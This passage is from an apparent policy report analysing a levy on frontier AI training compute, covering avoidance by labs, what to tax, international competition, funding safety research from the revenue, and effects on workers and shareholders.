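The best evidence that they would comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. Its *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Its *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up through better ideas, copying and clever use of rivals' models. It concludes that they can narrow the gap but probably can't close it, because compute is the biggest factor in who competes at the frontier.

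However, labs need far less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall for models from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

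By this reference's calculation from these figures, a one-off cut in training compute would matter fairly little. If compute grows fivefold a year and each unit becomes ten times as useful, the combined effect is a 50-fold increase each year. A levy that permanently halved every lab's training compute would therefore set the frontier back by about two months. A levy that halved the yearly growth in compute, from fivefold to two and a half times, would do more, slowing progress by about 18 percent for as long as it lasted.

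This assumes that software improves at the same rate however labs use their chips, which is probably too pessimistic about the levy. Labs use a lot of compute to test new ideas, and some ideas help more at large scale. In one set of experiments that Epoch describes, an older design needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in small runs and 26 times as much in runs 30 times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as far as a lab has the compute to use them, so capability would eventually stop growing if compute did.

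If that version is roughly right, a compute levy slows both training and the gains from better software. But the experiments used small models, and applying their results to frontier systems means extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. Epoch also notes that capabilities improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A compute levy would do little to stop labs from buying better data.

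### Getting the same capability with less taxed compute

*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that let a developer build a frontier model while staying below a legal limit on training compute. The developer can fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of other models, expand a trained model into a larger one, or let the finished model use more compute for each answer. All four would also reduce the developer's bill under a tax on training compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

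Using more compute on each answer may be the easiest way to make up for less training, because a lab can shift chips from training to inference without any new research. If the resulting system can plan a cyberattack by running for an hour, training it with less compute has hardly lowered the risk.

Distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, also saves compute. Epoch guesses that it can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. When DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 62 percent on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 72 percent for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 34 percent. Distillation needs a strong model to copy, so it helps followers more than the leader. It would therefore do more to weaken a tax meant to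 stop dangerous abilities from spreading than a tax meant to slow the first lab to reach them.

Under a flat rate, a developer saves no tax by splitting a large training run into several smaller ones. Splitting can save tax if the levy exempts small runs or charges large ones a higher rate, so the tax office would then have to add up all the compute behind each model, including the compute behind any models that helped to train it. Very small runs may escape the tax altogether. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that falling compute requirements will eventually let people train dangerous models on clusters that no government monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

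Avoidance changes the right rate as well as the effect. Suppose that in the example of three identical labs, each unit of training that a lab gives up leads it to add 0.6 units of untaxed work that is just as dangerous. Cutting a unit then spares others only 40 percent of the harm:

best rate = $5 billion × (1 − 0.6) = $2 billion per unit

A tax rate of $5 billion would make labs give up training that is worth more to them than the harm prevented by giving it up. If each unit of training they gave up led to more than one unit of untaxed work, a tax at any rate would raise the risk.

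A tax would also give labs more reason to look for efficient methods, which might later make dangerous systems cheaper for everyone. Epoch thinks a shortage of compute pushes companies to take risks on ideas that could save a lot of it. But it also points out that reasoning models and many other big advances came from companies with plenty of compute, since experiments need a lot of it. So taxing experiments along with training would probably slow the search for efficient methods, while taxing only the final training run would encourage it.

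### Chips, hours or finished runs

A tax on final training runs would miss most of the compute that labs use. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* includes an estimate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. The final run can also shrink while the total grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A tax on final runs would have charged OpenAI less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is newer and more capable.

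| What the levy counts | Who could measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Chipmakers, customs officers, data-centre inspectors | Falls mostly on companies that are not frontier labs |
| Chip-hours used for training and research | Cloud companies, or labs that run their own data centres | Labs can pass training off as serving customers |
| Finished training runs | Labs, with checks against cloud records | Leaves out experiments |

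Chips are easy to count, but we can tell little about how they are used from who owns them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If a lab rents its computing capacity, a tax on chips would affect it only by raising the rent it pays.

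Chip-hours are the closest measure of frontier training compute as the levy defines it. Irwin and colleagues note that large cloud companies already record how much compute customers use and whether they are training or running models. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) cautions that a cloud company knows how much compute a customer has ordered but may struggle to verify what it is for, and that some companies sell "confidential" computing, which prevents them from seeing the customer's data.

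Modern training also looks more like inference than it used to. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, so a training run includes huge numbers of attempts, which the model generates just as it would generate answers for a customer. One solution would be to tax all of a lab's chip-hours, then credit the hours that its sales records account for. The lab would have to prove that it had served customers, which is easier than an inspector proving that it hadn't. But because inference for customers would be untaxed, a lab could still use more of it as a substitute for training.

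One party can owe the levy while another collects it. Faivre and Cen compare this with a sales tax, which the shopper owes and the shop collects. A cloud company could add the levy to a lab's bill in the same way. A lab with its own data centres would be reporting on itself, so checking its reports would require inspections or meters built into the chips.

The unit taxed also matters, because AI chips deliver about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year. A fixed charge per operation that adds 50 percent to the price today would add about 165 percent after three years. A fixed charge per chip-hour would get weaker, since each new chip does more in an hour. A percentage of spending would keep pace with prices, but a company that makes its own chips could bill its AI lab very little for them. And if each operation yields ten times as much capability next year, the government would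 have to keep revising the rate of any of these charges to keep up with the danger.

Irwin and colleagues rate a tax on operations as easy to audit but a high risk to innovation, and they prefer taxing tokens partly because of that risk. If a levy is meant to slow training, however, the effect on innovation is largely intended. The objection is stronger against a tax that small developers and universities also have to pay.

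### Labs in other countries

In the example of three identical labs, a levy of 2 with all the revenue refunded leaves each lab 1 better off. Suppose instead that one lab is abroad and pays nothing. Each home lab cuts one unit of compute, losing 2 in profit and gaining 2 from lower risk, so it only breaks even. The foreign lab cuts nothing and gains 2. If the foreign lab then adds one unit, perhaps because chips have become cheaper, each home lab ends up 1 worse off than with no levy, and total compute falls by one unit instead of two.

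This leaves out the race between labs. In Gan's contest model, if a national levy delayed the two domestic labs among three evenly matched ones by four months, each domestic lab's chance of winning would fall from 33 to 30 percent, and the foreign lab's would rise to 40 percent. Refunding only the levy would not compensate the domestic labs for their lower chances.

Even a short delay can matter. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. If a levy slowed American labs by the 18 percent in the earlier calculation and Chinese labs kept their pace, the lead would shrink by about two months a year and disappear in a little over three years. Chinese labs probably wouldn't keep their pace, since they learn partly by copying American advances and would have fewer to copy. But a shrinking lead could itself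 be dangerous. According to Jensen's summary, safety can be especially bad when one lab is only slightly ahead, because the laggards may give up safety to catch up.

Domestic labs could also move their training abroad. This would take time, because a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, but they could choose foreign sites for their next ones. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests how such moves affect tax revenue. When the simulated share of AI computing located at home drops from 100 to 20 percent, a levy on the value of AI services recognised in the country still raises about 3.7 percent of output, whereas a tax on the servers would lose its base. This result follows directly from how each tax is defined, but it suggests that a compute levy would be better protected if it didn't depend on where the servers are.

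The government could instead tax the training behind any model sold in the country, wherever the training takes place. An American lab would then gain nothing by training abroad, and a foreign lab would have to pay the tax to sell to American customers. The tax office would need reliable records from foreign data centres. It would also collect nothing on models that foreign labs give away. That is a serious gap, since Epoch AI finds that the best downloadable models have been only about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

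Export controls limit how many chips foreign labs can get, so they could stop a rival from buying the chips that a levy freed up. They also give domestic labs some room to slow down. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so it could halve its spending and still spend over five times as much as the two together. Epoch expects the gap between American and Chinese labs to last for two or three years, but is less sure after that, because Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them through the cloud and eventually make their own.

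Cloud rental is the easiest of these to tax. If the tax applied to everyone who rented large amounts of compute from an American company, a Chinese lab would pay the same rate as an American one. The cloud company would have to know who its customers really were. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes identity checks, usage logs and inspections for this purpose, modelled on banks' rules against money laundering. Foreign labs could switch to a cloud company in another country, unless the United States sold advanced chips only to cloud companies that collected the tax.

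A shared international tax rate would restore the original result, in which all three labs are 1 better off. Each government could keep the revenue from its own labs and choose its own refunds. But if one country left the scheme while the others stayed, its lab would gain 2 instead of 1. That country would have a reason to stay only if it expected the scheme to end when it left, because its lab would then gain nothing.

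A government could also cheat while staying in the agreement, by charging its labs the agreed rate and returning the money as a subsidy for each chip-hour, which would cancel the levy. Inspectors who counted chip-hours might catch a lab hiding a data centre, but they would have much more trouble spotting a government that returned the levy through cheap electricity or a generous defence contract.

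## Paying for safety work from the same revenue

Even a government that doesn't return the levy through subsidies has to split the revenue between refunds and safety work. In the example of three identical labs, a levy of $2 billion a unit raises $27 billion, and the labs need $24 billion of that back to be no worse off. That leaves at most $3 billion, or 11 percent of the revenue, for a safety fund.

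### What the refunds leave over

Raising the levy brings in more money but doesn't always leave more for safety. The table extends the example to other rates, using this reference's own figures, in billions of dollars.

| Levy per unit | Revenue | Refunds the labs need | Left for safety | Public's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 12.75 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 27 | 24 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 36 | 33.75 | 2.25 | 13.5 |
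| 4 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 18 |
| 5 | 45 | 48.75 | −3.75 | 22.5 |

The fund is largest at a levy of 2, the rate the labs would choose for themselves. Above that rate, the refunds they need grow faster than the revenue.

The 11 percent also depends on the generous assumption that labs bear half of the total harm. If each unit did 0.1 of harm to each lab instead of 1, the fund would be largest at a levy of 0.2, which would raise about 3.5 and leave only 0.03, less than 1 percent, for safety work. In a dangerous race, however, the labs in Gan's model would come out ahead even if the government kept the whole charge, so all of it could pay for safety.

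The ceiling rises if the safety work benefits the labs themselves. Suppose each dollar the fund spends is worth b dollars to the three labs combined. At a levy of 2, the most it can spend, in billions, is

3 / (1 − b)

If a dollar of safety work is worth 50 cents to the labs, the fund can spend 6, and if it is worth 75 cents, the fund can spend 12. At 89 cents or more, the labs need no refund, and the fund can spend all 27.

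A lab that funds research all three labs can use gets only a third of the benefit, so it will fund the research alone only if each dollar spent produces at least $3 in total benefit to the three labs. Research that produces $2 per dollar would therefore go unfunded, even though every lab would gain by sharing the cost.

The public could also contribute. At a levy of 2 it gains 9 from the lower risk, and if it paid all of that into the fund, the fund could spend 12. Nobody would then be worse off than with no levy, even if the safety work achieved nothing. If the work did reduce the risk, the public could pay more and still be no worse off.

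### What a levy would raise

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of the year, including $9.9 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's stock-market filing. If Anthropic spends only as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for the year will be nearly $29 billion, and the two companies together will spend about $80 billion.

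Only part of this is for research and training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on serving customers, which puts research at 60 percent. OpenAI's projected research compute of $9 billion in 2025 was a little over half of its budget. Both companies have far more customers now, so half is a reasonable guess for research's share in 2026. That gives a combined tax base of $40 billion.

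Google, Meta and xAI are harder to include. If Epoch AI's estimated shares of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 still hold, the five leading labs together use at most about five times as much compute as OpenAI, so they spend at most about $125 billion on research and training. The table assumes $80 billion, and its last column applies the 11 percent from the example.

| Levy | Revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic | Revenue from all five | Left for safety, all five |
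|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.4 billion | $0.8 billion | $90 million |
| 5% | $2 billion | $4 billion | $440 million |
| 10% | $4 billion | $8 billion | $890 million |

These are revenues before the labs cut back. Each percentage point of tax raises $0.8 billion from the five labs. This is less than a quarter of the earlier rough figure of $3.5 billion, which was based on spending on data centres for all uses.

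A levy on finished training runs alone would raise far less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to those runs.

The tax base is also growing very quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and its spending now runs close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Revenue from a fixed-percentage levy on that spending would have grown about ninetyfold in three years. No research field could hire good people that fast, so it would be sensible to save some of the money in boom years. The fund would need those savings if AI investment collapsed, or if the levy succeeded in making labs train much less.

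Even the smallest figure in the table is substantial compared with what governments spend on AI safety. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, had an annual budget of about £66 million (a little under $90 million). A 1 percent levy that refunded 89 percent of its revenue could pay for another institute of that size.

### How much safety spending is justified

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimates how much a country should be willing to spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI by weighing the cost against the lives it could save. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

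In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that the United States should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety every year for a decade. He also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was tiny or the money did too little to reduce it.

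One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school. A 10 percent levy on the five labs would raise less than 3 percent of that amount, and even taking their entire $80 billion research budget would raise only about a quarter of it. Spending on the scale Jones has in mind would have to come from general taxation.

But Jones's figures look too high. In the baseline case, spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, if GDP is $85,000 per person. It would lower the risk of death from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to include one year of the cost but ten years of the benefit. In his introduction, Jones does spread the cost correctly over time, and values removing the entire 1 percent risk at 5 to 10 percent of income a year,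 before considering how effective the spending would be.

Spending 1 percent of GDP on safety work for ten years would cost $8,500 per person. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.034 percentage points, worth $3,400 per person. If the risk were 5 percent, the lowest median estimate in surveys of AI researchers, the same spending would be worth about $17,000. So the spending can be justified if the risk is above roughly 2.5 percent, or if safety work is more effective than Jones assumes. Counting future generations, whom his baseline leaves out, can also justify it at a lower risk.

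None of this rules out a much smaller fund. Jones had to guess how much risk the money would remove, and on his curve the first billion dollars is only slightly more useful than the hundredth. In a field this small, the first billion would probably buy much better projects than the hundredth. He ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips used for AI, and spend the revenue on safety research, but he doesn't work out an answer.

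### Labs may cut their own safety work

A fund can spend $3 billion on safety without adding $3 billion of safety work. In 1986, the economists Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian analysed a government that taxes people to pay for something they already support voluntarily. If nobody's tax is more than they were giving, each giver cuts their contribution by exactly that tax, and total funding doesn't change.

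Suppose the three labs together spend $10 billion on safety research that all of them can use. The government takes $1 billion from each and spends it on the same research. The labs can then each cut their own spending by $1 billion, leaving the total research and each lab's remaining money unchanged.

This complicates the ceiling on the fund. If labs cut their own safety work by the full amount the government diverts from their refunds, they lose nothing and would readily accept a larger fund. They would therefore accept the fund most easily when it adds the least safety work overall.

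Bergstrom and his colleagues also showed that total spending does rise if some of the money comes from people who weren't contributing, or if a contributor pays more in tax than it used to give. A levy would probably meet both conditions, since some labs do very little safety research that others can use. People also offset a tax less than the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment that James Andreoni published in 1993, participants cut their voluntary contributions to a shared pot by about 70 cents for each dollar they were required to contribute.

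Labs also have commercial reasons to do safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the cost. The supplier doesn't, but it can charge a higher fee for a safer model.

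Competition generally leads the agencies to do more safety work than would maximise the companies' joint profits. The supplier may do too little, because it bargains over its fee and keeps only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. Suppose the agencies do some safety work of their own and pay flat subscriptions, the two sides have equal bargaining power, and the supplier must collect four times as much safety data to make it twice as useful to an agency. By this reference's calculation from Tsoy's formulas, the supplier then collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profits.

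The agencies also respond to the supplier much as Bergstrom and his colleagues would expect. If an agency wants 10 units of safety work, it adds 6 when the supplier provides 4, and 2 when the supplier provides 8. The total stays at 10 until the supplier alone provides more than that. Tsoy emphasises that the total never falls, but a subsidy that raised the supplier's contribution from 4 to 8 would only shift 4 units of work from the agency to the supplier.

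Tsoy suggests that a regulator could subsidise the supplier and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies in the market. That is close to a levy with a safety fund, but the model covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes. An agency will pay extra for a chatbot that makes fewer embarrassing mistakes, but it has no reason to pay extra for one whose supplier is less likely to cause a disaster, because a disaster caused by a rival's supplier would hurt it just as much. Labs left to the market will therefore probably do plenty of work on reducing everyday errors and too little on preventing catastrophes.

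So the fund should pay for safety work that labs wouldn't otherwise buy, such as outside teams that try to break a model's safeguards, or research on systems that no customer uses yet. The government could also give each lab its refund only if the lab maintains its own safety spending. That would prevent open cuts, although a lab could still move its best safety researchers to other work and keep the safety budget the same.

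### A faster race

Successful safety research can still reduce risk by less than expected, because labs are willing to go faster when speed is less dangerous. Gan works out how the three racing labs would react in the high-danger case if safety research became more productive.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe if labs keep the same pace | Chance after labs adjust their pace |
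|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% |

The faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain. At double the productivity, the labs put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, and they would put in more if the model didn't reserve the other 5 percent for safety.

Some of this acceleration is reasonable, because even under a common rule for all three labs, the best pace rises as safety research improves and arriving early becomes less dangerous. But making safety research 1.25 times as productive lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about one percentage point under the common rule, from 5.8 to 4.9 percent, compared with nine points in a race. A levy that slowed the labs would therefore leave less risk for the research it funds to reduce.

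Gan's model also gives a rough estimate of what the revenue could buy. Its labs use ten times as much compute for capability research as for safety, so a 10 percent levy on capability research would raise as much as they spend on safety compute. Spending it all on safety compute would double that compute, but safety knowledge would build up only 21 percent faster, because half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns. The chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent. If only 11 percent of the revenue went to safety, knowledge would build up less than 3 percent faster.

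A bigger fund would not be a substitute for the slowdown. If every lab put 25 percent of its compute into safety, five times the baseline, the chance of catastrophe in the race would still be 53.6 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1 percent.

Some safety research also speeds up AI directly. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer, came partly from work on getting AI to do what people want. The method made models better behaved and much easier to sell. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times bigger.

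The harm such side effects could do can be estimated from Gan's numbers. At the racing pace, arriving a month earlier adds about 0.083 to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. A safety project that also brought the arrival date forward by a month would have to remove at least 6 percent of the danger to offset this. Testing and security work seem less likely to speed up arrival than research that makes models more obedient, though a good test can also help a lab release its next model sooner.

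### Levies that pay for research

Farmers in many countries pay levies for research that they can all use. Australian grain growers pay about 1 percent of their crop's value to the Grains Research and Development Corporation. The federal government matches the corporation's research spending, up to 0.5 percent of the industry's output. The agriculture minister appoints the corporation's chair, and a selection committee nominates the other directors, so neither the growers nor the government has complete control.

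This work is worth more to the industry than it costs, but not to any single farm. Public matching funds are more controversial. In 2011, Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, argued that farmers would have paid for much of the research anyway. It recommended halving the limit on matching funds, but the government left the limit unchanged.

Research that benefits an industry can still leave some of its members worse off. If a new variety of wheat cuts costs only on irrigated farms, those farms grow more and the price of wheat falls. A farm without irrigation still pays the levy for the research but sells its crop for less. Similarly, a safety technique that suits one lab's systems could help that lab win the race at its rivals' expense.

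Even if the safety work's total benefit to labs is large enough for all of them to break even, an unequal split can leave some worse off. Suppose the fund spends 6 of the 27 in the example, and each dollar spent is worth 50 cents to the labs in total. If the three labs share the benefit of 3 equally, each breaks even. If one lab gets all of it, that lab is 2 better off and the other two are each 1 worse off.

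British growers have voted down levies that they didn't think were worth the money. Until recently, horticultural businesses paid 0.5 percent of their sales to the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board, a public body. In ballots in 2021, 61 percent of the horticultural growers who voted wanted to end their levy, as did 66 percent of the potato growers, and the government abolished both. The growers may have misjudged how much the research earned them. But a compute levy that depended on the consent of a few labs would also have to seem worth the money to them, and far fewer voters would decide.

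### Levies that pay for harm

Britain's gambling levy is closer to a safety fund, because it pays for work on harm to other people. It became compulsory in April 2025. Online casinos and bookmakers pay 1.1 percent of their gross gambling yield, which is what customers stake minus what they win. Physical casinos and betting shops pay 0.5 percent, and the lowest rate is 0.1 percent. An online casino with a yield of £100 million owes £1.1 million and gets no refund.

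The government expected to raise about £100 million a year. Half goes to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, collects the money but doesn't choose the projects. The health service runs treatment, the public research funder UK Research and Innovation runs the research programme, and government health bodies oversee prevention.

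Under the earlier voluntary system, each company decided how much to give and to whom. Donations to the main charity, GambleAware, had reached roughly £50 million a year, so about half of the new levy replaced money the industry was already giving. Labs that now fund outside safety research would probably stop their voluntary funding too if they had to pay for the research through a levy. The research might become more independent even if it didn't grow.

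Britain spends half of its gambling fund on treatment, which can help people after the harm has happened. Treatment would not be possible after a catastrophe that killed most people, so an AI safety fund would have to spend all its money on research and prevention.

The source of the money also affects how reliable it is. TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* describes a plan by law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel to offer tax credits for safety research and for buying safe AI, and to fund public safety research with rising penalties on companies that don't comply. This keeps the research money separate from any refunds, but that money would shrink as companies complied, even if the research problems remained unsolved.

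A levy on all frontier compute would provide money whether or not the labs behaved well. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A later Congress could use the same procedure to redirect the money. Labs would have less reason to accept smaller refunds if they expected that. The fund would therefore need some protection from the annual budget, such as its own board and money committed several years ahead.

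## Whether the public is left no worse off

So far this report has treated the public as a single party that gains $3 billion for each unit of compute the labs give up. That figure counts only the avoided danger. Slower frontier development also delays new medicines, slows economic growth and changes wages, and some people would lose more from these effects than they gained in safety.

### The economists' case against taxing compute

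Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government that can tax what people consume should generally not tax what businesses use to produce it. This result is the basis of the main argument against taxing compute. Suppose a drug company can test a compound with $100 of computing or $120 of laboratory work (the numbers are invented). A 30 percent tax raises the cost of computing to $130, so the company chooses the laboratory. The treasury collects nothing, and the test uses up an extra $20 of labour and materials. A tax on the finished drug could have raised money without changing how the company tested the compound.

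Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, class chips and data centres as capital that companies can keep producing, like machinery, and would rather tax AI services when consumers buy them. In their model, a government can replace any constant tax on income from capital with a higher consumption tax, adjust the tax on wages, and leave every household at least as well off and some better off. So if a compute tax exists to raise revenue, replacing it in this way is a Pareto improvement. The proof assumes that households respond to interest rates in the same way, that their relative earning power never changes and that they can borrow freely.

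Their shorter article, *The future of tax policy* (2026), compares a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". The article discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that Anthropic had no input.

The economist Brian Albrecht (briancalbrecht) thinks the best tax rate might even be negative. Companies learn by building chips and training models, and some of what they learn helps others who didn't pay for it. AI is also a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so its makers can't charge for most of the inventions it makes possible. Both are positive externalities, and the standard remedy for those is a subsidy. He adds that the waste from a tax grows with the square of its rate, and that a tax on capital tends to lower wages.

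*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the think tank ITIF, cites official projections that American productivity will grow 1.4 percent a year until 2035, whereas in the 1960s growth often exceeded 3 percent. AI could help close that gap. Ten years at 3 percent would leave output per hour about 17 percent higher than ten years at 1.4 percent. ITIF also expects higher costs to discourage small firms most, and investment to move to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates.

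### How much of it applies to a tax on risk

Suppose the drug company's $100 of computing also does $30 of harm to bystanders. The true cost of the computing is then $130, so switching to the laboratory saves $10. A tax equal to the harm now improves the company's choice, though the same tax distorted it when the computing was harmless. The argument from production efficiency therefore applies only to the part of the rate that exceeds the harm. Korinek and Lockwood accept this. They list taxing negative externalities among the lessons of standard theory, and in a footnote they exclude existential risk from AI from their analysis.

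Most computing poses no risk of catastrophe, though, and a tax on all of it would still lead the drug company to replace computing with laboratory work for no good reason. The Reason Foundation objects in *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* that computing isn't a vice like smoking, and that an across-the-board cut in AI use would sacrifice medical advances and engineering work. This objection is strong against a general compute tax but weaker against one limited to a few companies' frontier training.

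A training levy should also affect prices less than Albrecht expects, because it doesn't make each answer cost the lab more. He argues that a tax on training would raise the cost of every product that uses the model. A 10 percent levy on the five leading labs would raise about $8 billion a year, or about $24 per American if the labs recovered all of it from American customers. Users would probably lose more by waiting longer for better models.

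Spillovers reduce the public's gain from the levy. Suppose that, in the example of three identical labs, each unit of compute also gives other people $1 billion of benefits that the labs can't charge for. The Pigouvian rate then falls from $5 billion to $4 billion, and the public's gain from a $2 billion levy falls from $9 billion to $6 billion. If the spillovers were worth more than $3 billion a unit, any cut in compute would leave the public worse off.

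The public would also lose some growth, whatever the tax is for. On the earlier estimate, a tax that halved every lab's training compute would delay the frontier by about two months. If AI alone would raise growth from 1.4 to 3 percent, the most generous reading of ITIF's hope, then by this reference's calculation the delay would lower American output by about 0.27 percent in every later year. That is roughly $240 per person a year, or $7,300 over 30 years. Jones's figures imply that avoiding each percentage point of risk of death is worth $100,000, so the delay would have to lower the risk by at least 0.07 points to make up for the loss.

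If the risk of extinction were 5 percent, and safety work reduced it by a tenth each year, a two-month delay would lower it by about 0.09 percentage points. That would be barely enough for the levy to leave the public no worse off. The levy would meet this test easily if the risk were higher, but an AI boom much bigger than ITIF describes would make the test harder to meet.

Albrecht distrusts calculations like this because, he writes, once people can claim any externality they like, the argument becomes a mess of assertions that AI is wonderful or will kill us. He has a point, since the conclusion here depends on two numbers nobody has measured. But leaving out the risk amounts to assuming, also without measurement, that it is zero.

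The blog Bayesian Investor replies that Albrecht is describing the best tax for normal times, and that policy should soon give more weight to avoiding ruin, meaning a government debt crisis after AI takes people's jobs, than to maximising wealth. It proposes adding a temporary compute tax only after a 30 percent value-added tax and other taxes have reached their practical limits. This reasoning seems stronger for extinction, since countries recover from debt crises.

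### Workers and shareholders

Slower progress in frontier AI would help some workers and hurt others. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers into three kinds: those AI can replace, such as translators and routine coders; those who build AI and also work alongside it, such as machine-learning engineers; and those who can use AI in their work but neither build it nor are replaced by it, such as nurses. As AI becomes more productive, the wages of replaceable workers fall, those of AI builders grow faster than the economy, and those of workers like nurses grow at the same rate as the economy.

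The simplest version of the model leaves out the nurses and has equal numbers of the other two kinds of worker, and only the builders build AI. Suppose both kinds earned $50,000 before anyone used AI. The table gives this reference's own calculations from Jackson and Kanik's equations, assuming that competing companies sell AI at cost.

| AI productivity, compared with when businesses first adopt it | Replaceable worker | AI builder | Both together |
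|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| 3.5 times | $26,700 | $93,500 | $120,300 |
| 4 times | $25,000 | $100,000 | $125,000 |

If a levy held AI at 3.5 times instead of 4, each replaceable worker would gain about $1,700 a year and each builder would lose about $6,500. Not counting the benefit of lower risk, workers as a group would be worse off, and the replaceable workers wouldn't gain enough to compensate the builders.

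AI causes the fall from $50,000 to $25,000, and the levy only makes that fall smaller. A promise that the levy will leave nobody worse off than they would be without it therefore doesn't entitle a displaced translator to anything. Voters might reasonably want a promise that AI itself will leave nobody worse off, but keeping that promise would take more money.

Taxing AI companies' profits would not at first raise enough to cover workers' wage losses. If competition keeps the price of AI at cost, there is no profit to tax, so Jackson and Kanik consider a monopolist. When AI is only slightly more productive than the minimum at which anyone would buy it, the monopolist sells little at a thin margin and makes a tiny profit. But wages fall for all workers who compete with AI, including those who keep their old jobs. By this reference's calculation, the entire profit would cover about 5 percent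 of these workers' losses when AI is 10 percent more productive than that minimum, and about 37 percent when it is twice as productive. In the paper's simulation, profits cover the full loss only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as the minimum.

A tax on AI builders is enough to compensate the other workers at every stage, because the builders' gains always exceed the other workers' losses. In the bottom row of the table, a 25 percent tax on builders would restore the replaceable workers to $50,000 and leave the builders with $75,000. Compensation would be harder in practice than in the model, which assumes that people work just as hard whatever the tax.

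Jackson and Kanik add that the "builders" can include the owners of chips, energy and land that AI needs. A compute levy would take some of that income, so it could help pay displaced workers. But the treasury can't give those workers money that it has promised to refund to a lab.

A lab's refund protects its own shareholders but not those of chipmakers or cloud companies, which lose sales when labs buy less. Some of what they lose would be rent, meaning profit beyond what it takes to get the chips made. If a chip costs $10,000 to produce, including a normal return, and sells for $30,000, its maker will still produce it at $28,000. Korinek and Lockwood consider such rents close to ideal to tax, although in practice they are hard to distinguish from a reward for taking risks. The "no worse off" standard would still require the government to give back the $2,000 the chipmaker loses.

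### People who may not live to see it

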